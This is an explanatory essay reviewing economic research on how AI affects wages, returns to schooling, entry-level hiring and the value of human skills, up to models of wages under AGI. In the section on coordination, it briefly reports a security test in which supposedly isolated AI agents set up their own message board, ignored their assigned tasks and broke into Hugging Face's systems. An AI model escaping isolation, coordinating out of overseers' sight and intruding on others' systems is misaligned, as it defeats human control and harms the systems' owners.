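To test the model, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used pay records from January 2018 to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey. They ranked occupations using a 2021 index that measures how much the abilities each occupation requires overlap with what AI can do. They compared the most exposed quarter, which includes software developers, accountants and secretaries, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, janitors and waiters.

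For each group, they estimated how much an extra year of schooling or experience added to pay before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared workers within the same occupation, so the results do not simply reflect accountants earning more than janitors. The table gives the changes in log points. One log point is about 1 percent.

| An extra year of | Change in what it adds to pay, exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones |
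|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 |

Before the release, an extra year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in the exposed occupations. Afterward, that premium was about 7 percent smaller. In the unexposed occupations, an extra year added 1.7 log points in both periods. For two workers in the same exposed occupation with a four-year difference in schooling, the change reduces the better-educated worker's pay advantage from about 35 percent to about 32 percent.

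The negative figure for people with 25 years of experience means that their latest year added slightly less to their pay than it would have before, not that their pay fell. Summed over a whole career, the estimates imply that such a worker's pay lead over a beginner grew by about 2 percent.

These numbers measure differences in pay between workers, not how much anyone earns. An extra year of schooling can add less to pay even while everybody in the occupation gets a raise. Hourly pay rose by about a quarter in both groups between the two periods, before adjusting for inflation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also estimate that a worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 of experience earned about 3 percent less than expected. This estimate is less secure than those in the table because, unlike them, it assumes that average pay in the two groups would otherwise have grown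 at the same rate.

### How far to trust the fall in the return to schooling

Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked whether the pandemic could have produced a similar result. Using only data up to 2021, they pretended that ChatGPT had come out in January 2020 and found that the return to schooling changed by −0.02 log points, which is effectively zero. The main estimate shrank only to −0.49 when they left out computer and mathematical occupations, where technology firms had laid off many people.

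The treatment of high earners makes more difference. To protect their privacy, the survey does not publish their exact pay. This affects 11.5 percent of records in the exposed occupations but only 0.7 percent in the unexposed ones. Until March 2023 the Census Bureau recorded these workers' pay as a fixed cap of $2,884.61 a week. It then switched to an average for top earners, only months after ChatGPT's release. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume only that a top earner made at least a certain amount, and estimate the rest statistically. That minimum is the cap under the old system and the highest exact pay recorded that month under the new one. If they instead take the new averages at face value, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks to 0.09 log points and could be due to chance.

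They have good reason not to give all top earners in a month the same pay, because doing so erases any pay differences between those with more and less schooling. When they apply the old cap to the whole period, the fall is 0.53 log points, close to the original estimate. However, they cite a working paper by Absawy that uses the same survey and reports a rising education premium. The results may differ because the two papers treat high earners differently.

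A harder problem is that the return to schooling also falls when Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare two groups that AI barely affects. Between the second-lowest quarter of occupations by exposure and the lowest, it falls by 0.49 log points, almost as much as in the main comparison. They point out that this gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, whereas the gap in the main comparison was stable. But the result shows that something other than AI can produce a fall of this size.

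The timing is also odd if AI is the cause. AI systems were at their weakest in the first year after the release, and many firms had yet to adopt them, but the return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points that year, more than the average for the whole period. The evidence that schooling now pays less in exposed occupations is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is responsible.

The early-career gain from experience depends more on the choice of exposure index. With an index based on tasks instead of abilities, the return to schooling still falls by 0.42 log points, but the gain at three years of experience drops to 0.06 and could be due to chance. Changes in hiring could also have affected the result. If employers hired fewer beginners and chose the most able ones, early-career pay would change even if the market value of practice had not.

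### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three-fifths rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

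Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer newcomers, not because those already in exposed jobs left or lost them more often than before.

Base pay hardly changed in response. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may be slow to adjust salaries, or that automating expert tasks lowered pay by about as much as automating easy ones raised it. Their data also exclude bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs. The adjustment so far has been mainly in employment, as it was for telephone operators, rather than in pay, as it was at first for handloom weavers.

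To see whether AI was replacing workers or helping them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Some users hand over a whole task, while others work through it with the model. The more an occupation's use leaned towards handing over whole tasks, the more employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation. In occupations where people mostly worked through tasks with the model, young workers saw no such fall and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly.

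Employment also grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the first pattern disappears but the second remains.

### Other explanations

Education makes the result harder to interpret. Controlling for the share of graduates cuts the estimated gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure is the right one if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it supplies what they learned at university, the smaller figure leaves out part of AI's effect. These two explanations can't be separated with these data, because highly exposed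 occupations are mostly graduate occupations.

The pandemic also complicates the timing. By mid-2020 the most exposed occupations had gained 13 points on the least exposed, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the loss reversed that gain. The other 17 came after November 2022, which fits an effect of AI better than a return to normal.

ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They present their results as early indicators and do not claim to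 have measured the effect of AI.

Some economists blame higher interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Adjusting for them barely changes the estimate. AI exposure is lower in the jobs that suffer most when borrowing is expensive, such as construction, although the measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and may miss what happened to office jobs. Remote work is a more serious rival explanation, because beginners may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI, whereas it accounts for little in the ADP data. The two teams used different data, so neither result rules out the other.

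### The Danish evidence

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because they know which workers used AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not.

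Humlum and Vestergaard found that by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' earnings or hours, and they ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some users moved into new occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But they were too few to affect the average, and chatbots may not have caused the faster growth, since many people change occupation for better pay.

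Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were no more likely than others to have cut jobs for young workers. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

Their comparison of chatbot users with non-users would miss a fall in pay that affected both groups, though. If AI lowers the market price of a skill, it lowers it for everyone who sells that skill, including people who don't use chatbots. A handloom weaver's pay fell whether or not he ever worked a power loom. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would also miss a fall in hiring if the firms without AI were hiring less too because they expected to adopt it soon. The Danish records also end before AI agents could complete long tasks with little supervision.

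Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, counted how often economists thanked a research assistant in 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The share of papers that did so fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after it. The sharpest drop was in a small series on statistical methods, where only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant and 8 disclosed using AI. Thanks depend on manners as well as hiring, so the count is only a rough guide to how many assistants economists employ. Wallsten used Claude to read the papers, which might once have been a research assistant's job. Humlum and Vestergaard thank both a human assistant and a version of Claude.

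### Does AI close the gap between workers?

A randomised experiment suggests that AI helps people with less education more, whereas Levy Yeyati and colleagues' model assumes that it helps everyone equally. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve online, with rewards for good work, and gave some of them an AI assistant. People with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, about a quarter as much.

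In a follow-up exercise without AI, the gap between the education groups remained. The assistant had raised the quality of people's work without making their underlying skills equal. The task also needed no specialist training, so the result may not apply to the work of engineers or lawyers.

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, after giving a randomly chosen group an AI drafting tool. They measured separately what the lawyers could do with AI and what they had learned from using it. Attorneys who did not know which lawyers had the tool scored the drafts. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the tool improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, and that 91 of the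 lawyers completed the experiment.

At the end of the three months, lawyers in both groups reviewed a patent draft without any AI. According to a Korean summary of the experiment, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), lawyers with less than seven years' experience had improved their drafts more than senior lawyers while using the tool. In the unaided review, however, only the seniors benefited from having used it, by 0.45 standard deviations. The juniors showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out. Autor, interviewed in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), warned young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence".

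The result for juniors is uncertain. Only 24 of them took the unaided test, and only 7 had worked without the tool, which is too few to detect a moderate gain or loss. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. If the result holds up, an employer who judges juniors by their AI-assisted drafts will overestimate how close they are to their seniors in skill.

### Ide's argument about training

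Beginners can also miss out on practice because nobody hires them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each person spends half a career as a novice and half as an expert. Novices do routine work alongside experts and accept lower pay because they learn by watching them. If machines do the routine work, experts produce more cheaply and earn more. But fewer novices see how experts work, so the next generation of experts knows less and has less to pass on.

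In the model, firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine saves money immediately. The novice loses the training and has no savings to pay for it, and the people who would later have learned from that novice have no say in the decision. If machines are cheap enough, so little knowledge passes between generations that growth eventually stops.

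Ide estimates the cost with a formula for the fall in yearly growth of output per person, in percentage points:

fall in growth = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

In this formula, g is growth before automation (2 percent a year), a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on practice-based knowledge (65 percent). T is the number of years people spend at each career stage (20), and θ now measures how widely experts differ in what they know (0.5). Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by about 0.35. In the 30 percent case, Ide assumes that AI also gives output a one-time boost of 7 percent. Slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years and leaves output 14 percent lower by 2100 than it would have been without AI.

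Ide calls these figures an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out anything AI might add to innovation, and Ide assumes in calculating them that every entry-level task teaches something. The history of the Greenwich observatory's boy computers only partly supports that assumption, since the work launched Edwin Dunkin's career in astronomy but did the same for few other boys. Ide accepts that growth would not suffer if machines took over tasks that teach nothing.

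AI might also make up for some of the lost training by giving people expert advice on things they never learned. Ide's model allows for this, but the advice also gives novices less reason to learn. For now, there is more support for the argument's account of how harm could occur than for any estimate of how much has occurred. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but it will take years to find out whether those who missed these jobs become less capable experts.

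### Which skills have become cheaper

The evidence that cognitive skill has become cheaper is strongest for codified knowledge. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, the extra pay for a year of schooling has fallen by about 7 percent of its earlier value, or by 5 to 8 percent under the alternative caps on high earnings and the other main checks. AI may account for all or only part of this fall. Practice-based knowledge has not become cheaper overall and may be worth slightly more early in a career. Employers pay about as much for a beginner's work as they did in 2022, but they buy less of it.

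These changes are small compared with the fall in the price of machine cognition, which has been roughly 40 to 90 percent a year. They are also small compared with the effect in the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, where AI closed three quarters of the performance gap between education groups. One reason is that people without the usual degree still cannot compete for many jobs, even if AI would let them do the work well. Most employees also earn a salary for a bundle of tasks, and employers seldom cut salaries, so a machine that does one of those tasks cheaply does not immediately determine pay for the whole job.

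None of these studies measures which subjects have lost most. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data don't distinguish a year spent studying engineering from a year spent studying literature. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) use a model of how workers with different skills would move between occupations to forecast which skills and degrees will lose value. They predict that verbal skills will lose the most, while mathematical and manual skills will keep much of their value. They also predict that engineering and architecture degrees will gain value, while degrees in law, political science and philosophy will lose it.

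In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent and the ratio of high to low wages falls by 24 percent, mainly because AI makes difficult tasks easier for less skilled workers. The forecast for average wages depends heavily on how widely people adopt AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, which is highest for less skilled workers, the gain shrinks to 0.3 percent. In their model, each occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, and people earn their wages from those tasks.

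## How far wages could fall if machines can do all cognitive work

Other economists have asked what would happen to wages if machines could do every task. They usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing capacity (compute). Their answers range from average wages above today's to wages too low to live on.

### Pricing a worker in compute

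The most complete version of the hopeful case comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. For each kind of work in the model:

amount of work done = L + Q / α

L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the same work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be enormous. For a therapist, α includes whatever extra compute would make up for the lack of a human touch.

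Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, food, science and security as examples. Other work, perhaps including literature, hospitality and academic economics, is supplementary. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, and the price of that work does not rise without limit.

As compute grows, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy while machines did everything else. Machine output would keep growing while the energy supply stayed fixed, so a unit of compute would eventually be worth more producing energy than doing anything else. People could still work in energy, but alongside machines that do the same job.

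From then on, compute and labour no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up. Leaving aside supplementary work that machines never take over, the model gives:

output = A × (Q + C)

A is what one unit of compute produces, and C is the total compute needed to replace every worker at whichever task they can do that takes the most compute. If replacing a paralegal would take five units of compute, hiring one frees five units for other uses. Those units produce 5A, so competition sets the paralegal's pay at 5A. Buying more computers does not raise that pay, because the computers can now produce without the paralegal.

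People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them, because if they earned more, an employer could save money by automating the job.

Wages can approach this limit slowly or suddenly. If machines can already do a task but compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually as compute accumulates. If compute is plentiful but machines can't yet do some tasks, a worker's pay drops suddenly once machines can do every task that worker can. Recent prices suggest a pace somewhere in between, since a new machine ability tends to be expensive at first and cheap within a year or two.

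### Higher wages and a smaller share

Restrepo argues that average wages would nonetheless be higher than before AGI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much per person as they did before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which equals their wages in a competitive market. The move could not raise total output, because competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available workers and compute. So their wages must be at least as high as what they would produce the old way, and average wages must be at least as high as in the old economy.

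The result covers only the average wage, so people with particular skills can still lose heavily. The proof also compares full automation with an old economy that has no compute, whereas workers today already benefit from computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, therefore doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that pay tends to fall when machines take the most expert tasks.

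Even if wages do rise, they stop at the value of the compute that could replace the worker, while output grows with the total amount of compute. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, therefore shrinks towards zero. It can be no larger than:

C / (Q + C)

If replacing a person takes as many operations per second as the human brain performs, and that number is 10¹⁷, then C is 8 × 10²⁶ for eight billion people. Restrepo puts the world's current compute at 10²¹ operations per second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. The table shows the highest possible labour share at these two levels of compute and two levels in between, using three estimates of the brain's compute.

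| Machine compute, operations per second | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ | Brain at 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (today) | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.99999% |
| 10²⁶ | 7% | 89% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 7% | 44% |
| 10⁵⁴ (long run) | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 |

The top row shows how little computing capacity exists compared with eight billion brains. It does not describe today's economy, because the formula applies only once machines can do all bottleneck work. At 10¹⁷ operations per brain, compute would have to grow 800,000-fold for machines to match people. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) reports that the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, an 800,000-fold increase would take about 16 years.

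The brain estimate is close to arbitrary. Restrepo gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ in one passage and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. Trammell and Korinek use 10¹⁵ and conclude that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as the brain. At 10¹⁷, the same chips could run only 100,000.

The brain's compute may also be the wrong measure, because the model depends on how much compute a machine would use to replace a person's work. That can be far more or far less than the brain uses. Korinek and Suh point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

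The uncertainty mainly affects timing for the labour share. Using the highest brain estimate instead of the lowest delays the point when machines match people by about eight years, if compute keeps doubling every ten months. The uncertainty matters much more for wages, because pay is proportional to the estimate. If 10¹⁵ operations per second rented for $1 an hour, the three estimates in the table would cap pay at $1, $100 and $1,000 an hour. Better software lowers the cap by reducing the compute each task requires.

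Compute may not keep growing so fast. Thompson and colleagues note that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of computer vision halved every year. Several estimates show language model prices falling faster than that, so machines will probably take less time to become cheaper than people at reading and writing.

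A fall in labour's share of income can raise wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that it accounted for 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced workers' share. They find that some labour share between zero and one maximises wages, and that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are still above it. Below that point, further automation lowers wages, so their estimates give little reason to expect wages to hold up if the share approaches zero.

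### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists doubt that machines could leave people with nothing worth selling, even if the machines were better at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or design 10 gardens in an hour, while a person can translate 1 page or design 2 gardens. Designing a garden takes the machine as long as translating ten pages, but it takes the person only as long as translating half a page. The person should therefore design gardens and leave translation to the machine.

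But a machine-designed garden costs 10 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 20 cents an hour. That is twenty times what the person could earn by translating, but it may still be too little to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general point that people gain from trading with machines, but comparative advantage sets no minimum for what they earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that it also doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one.

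Restrepo points out that comparative advantage does not require each side to specialise completely. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often produces both goods, and its costs set the prices. In an economy with abundant compute, people are in the same position as the small country.

Optimists can reply that wages have kept rising while machines took over one task after another. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. But throughout that period, machines still could not do most work without people. The same was true when labourers' pay rose in the nineteenth century.

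Earning 20 cents an hour would not matter if food and housing had become equally cheap. Whether people could live on their wages therefore depends on which things stay scarce.

### A race between machines and investment

Capital can be scarce for a while, even if nothing else is. Korinek and Suh model work as a large number of small tasks that differ in how much compute they require. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. Employers need all the tasks done, so automating some makes the others more valuable, and wages rise at first.

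Wages fall to what a unit of capital earns when machines can do so many tasks that there isn't enough capital to do them all. Displaced workers move into the shrinking set of tasks that only humans can do, and the workers left over have to compete directly with machines. With the starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and no further investment, this happens once machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. Investment delays the fall by providing more machines for the automated tasks, which keeps workers scarce.

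| Scenario | What machines can do | Simulated wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks very soon, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

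"Collapse" here means a drop to about 36 percent of the starting wage, judging by the values that Korinek and Suh chose. That would be a disaster for most households, but in a rich country the wage would still be well above subsistence. Korinek and Suh also show that wages could grow rapidly again if machines automated research, because new technology would raise the output of both people and machines.

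People could also lose access to equipment. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI gets more out of every machine than a person does, it will outbid people for the use of machines and leave them with whatever they can earn without any. Trammell and Korinek describe a milder version, in which investors choose between robots and equipment for workers. If equipment receives a third of the income in the sector that employs people, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by about 29 percent, unless workers' productivity also rises. Wages fall because investors move money from workers' equipment into robots, even though total output grows.

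A reader of *Wages under superintelligence* objected that people could leave and run their own economy, as the Amish do. This is close to Restrepo's zone without AGI, and it depends on the residents having land and tools. A community that owns its farms could do it, but tenants would have to match the rent an AI company would offer for the same land.

### Land and energy

Land is the main reason for thinking that wages could fall below subsistence. Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

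output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, including AI systems that work as well as people, K is capital, W is land and A is now the level of technology. Investment can increase labour and capital but not land. If labour and capital both grow S-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by S⁻ᶜ.

The size of this effect depends on c, the share of income that goes to land. Trammell and Korinek put the share for all natural resources below 5 percent. Even at 5 percent, labour and capital would have to grow about a millionfold to halve wages, and modest technical progress could offset that loss. Scarce land is therefore a weak and distant threat to wages when they are measured by the goods in general that they can buy.

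The threat to wages is much stronger when they are measured in land. In Barnett's formula, the amount of land that an hour's pay can rent is proportional to W / L. If AI increases the effective workforce a thousandfold, an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land. Better technology does not help, because it raises rents as much as wages. A worker could then afford almost any manufactured product and still struggle to pay for a home or food grown in fields. *The Economics of Transformative AI* likewise suggests that energy, food and housing may become more expensive relative to human labour.

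This problem might not apply to food if people learned to grow much more of it on each acre. Energy use is also far from a fixed limit. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. But energy could be scarce for years if data centres were built faster than power stations.

When people do all the work, very low wages shrink the population, which makes labour scarce and pushes wages back up. AI systems that do the same work need no food, so Barnett expects the floor for wages to become the energy cost of running them, which may be less than a person needs to survive. Faster innovation could keep wages above that level for a long time, but Barnett argues that innovation must eventually slow. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹,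 far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. The argument from physical limits supports the guess for a century better than the one for 20 years. Barnett also thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after companies widely deploy AGI. A crash within 20 years would more likely come from AI workers multiplying faster than factories and railways, the race Korinek and Suh describe.

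Restrepo accepts that the argument for higher wages fails if people and machines compete for land or energy, because the zone without AGI would have to buy them at the new prices. Total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but a worker who owns no land might receive none of the gain. Thompson and colleagues raise the same objection about rare minerals and materials. They also question whether employers would keep paying workers what their work adds to output if the owners of AI held overwhelming political power.

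Even if wages fell below subsistence, people could live on dividends, public payments or charity, as Barnett points out, but they could no longer rely on selling their skills.

### Checking what machines produce

These models treat labour as uniform, but several economists think particular human abilities will stay scarce for longer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) say this of the ability to check machines' work. The cost of doing a task by machine falls as compute gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it depends on human time. If AI can write a thousand contracts in a minute, a lawyer is valuable for being able to tell which ones are sound.

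Employers will pay for checking only if mistakes cost them something. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm can profit by using such work unchecked while its customers or the public bear the risk. Checkers could then be scarce and badly needed but still not be well paid. Strict liability laws would raise demand for checkers. Catalini and colleagues expect much of the reward to go to whoever insures the results, but an insurer needs money to pay claims as well as skill at judging risks.

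Checking also takes less work when there is something to check against. GitHub's agents, for example, could compare their new program with the old one. Experts make their skill less scarce whenever they record their judgments in a form machines can learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar effect across the economy. If employers need every kind of task done, workers move to tasks for which machines have little data. Their work then generates the missing data, and their wages eventually stop growing.

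Firms can also have one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems share blind spots, so two of them may agree on the same mistake. This is a serious limitation now, but better or more varied systems could reduce it. Until then, the loss of junior training that Ide describes could raise pay for experienced checkers for some years, while making their profession harder to enter.

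### Judgment about what to do

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate the skill of carrying out a task from the judgment needed to direct it. Suppose a designer keeps improving a product until no further improvement comes to mind. If g is the chance of spotting another improvement at each step, and M is what each one is worth after costs, the whole process is worth:

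V = gM / (1 − g)

A designer with a g of 0.5 produces a value of M, and one with a g of 0.8 produces 4M. A design program that doubles M raises these values to 2M and 8M, so the gap between them grows from 3M to 6M. The program replaces skill at drawing and calculating but makes skill at spotting improvements more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues also consider judgment, the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. They argue that full automation requires someone to specify such choices in advance. As tools improve, a person's judgment on the spot becomes more valuable, and employers may have less reason to automate the whole process.

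This argument depends on the tool not changing g. If an AI system could suggest improvements good enough to raise everyone's g to at least 0.8, the weaker designer would catch up and the premium for judgment would disappear. Catalini and colleagues think AI agents are already moving in that direction, because the agents plan, act and learn from the results. Agrawal and colleagues themselves say that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment.

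Somebody still has to decide what the machines should do, but that decision usually falls to whoever owns them or holds the relevant office. Others will not necessarily pay for the ability to make it, just as nobody pays restaurant customers to order their meals, even though they know best what to order.

### Coordinating people and machines

Managers might keep their value for longer than specialists if machines could do each job well but worked badly together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, simulate a small economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at coding and writing but help others work together. A firm's best size depends on its members' average coordination ability, k:

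best number of workers = 1.75 / (1 − k) − 1

A firm works best with six members when k is 0.75 and with 34 when k is 0.95. When k is 1 or above, the best size has no limit. Firms can also rent any number of copies of an AI system for 1 each. A person who stays out of work gets 0.25.

| AI available in the simulation | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as able as the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
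| Better than anyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Coordinators overtake specialists in the last row because each one now improves the output of very capable machines. They still earn 80 percent less than they did without AI, but specialists' pay has fallen even further.

If AI instead has only modest skill at coding and writing but a coordination ability above 1, one giant AI firm supplies the larger of the two markets in the simulation. Some coordinators lose their jobs, while all the specialists keep theirs. If AI is better than people at everything, including coordination, no coordinator has work, but specialists can still find some in the smaller market because they cost little. The simulation uses invented values, and Imas and colleagues stress that its results are not forecasts.

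AI agents still coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over. They also describe a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up their own message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a coordination failure because the agents ignored their assigned tasks. But the break-in was itself a large joint effort, which suggests that AI agents may learn to work together before people learn to direct them.

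Copies of one AI system also share the same knowledge and can pass on a complete record of their work, which no human team can match. Demand for human coordinators could therefore be temporary, even if it grows for the next few years.

### Physical work

If AI could do all cognitive work but robots remained clumsy or expensive, people could still earn a living from manual work. Korinek and Suh suggest that their "burst of automation" scenario might look like this. In it, wages collapse even though many tasks still need people, because office workers and manual workers compete for the same jobs. Wages recover after several years, once investors have funded enough machines to make workers for the remaining tasks scarce again. A plumber would probably gain from cheaper diagnosis and design, but might lose more as former accountants retrained as plumbers.

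Walking over rough ground feels easy to people but takes a machine a lot of computation, which is partly why robots have lagged behind chatbots. Restrepo treats this difficulty as a cost and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires. Cheaper compute, or recordings of people at work that robots could learn from, would lower that cost.

Higher pay for manual work would also encourage employers to automate it, as happened with the power loom. Trammell and Korinek model robots that can do any job but are at first too expensive to use. Even if the robots never improve, employers start buying them once growth has pushed wages high enough. From then on, the cost of a robot limits what a worker can earn.

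### Services that buyers want from a person

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for anything a machine lacks. In the supporting example, few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor just because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues reply that sports spectators pay to see human effort and achievement, so a faster machine could not replace human athletes at any price.

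If such preferences last, Restrepo's cap on wages does not apply to the people who satisfy them. Suppose buyers always spend 5 percent of their income on services that only a person can provide. The labour share then cannot fall below 5 percent, and pay for these services grows as fast as the economy. If wages fall from 60 percent of income to 5 percent, total wages return to their old level once the economy has grown twelvefold. This is the strongest reason to doubt that wages must stagnate after AGI, but it depends on tastes that no economic model can predict. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts and religious services among the likely candidates, and say that theory cannot predict what such services would cost.

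The work left for people might be very unevenly paid. Millions of people can watch the same athlete, so few of those who want to make a living from sport can do so. Childcare and companionship could employ many more, but almost anyone can do this work, and people who had lost other jobs would compete for it. Pay could therefore be low even if no customer would accept a machine.

The preference for human workers may also weaken. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic", and give priests and judges as examples. If AI judges proved much fairer, it would be hard to justify sending defendants before human ones. If robots became hard to tell apart from people, customers might stop insisting on a human priest or carer, or might not know whether they had one.

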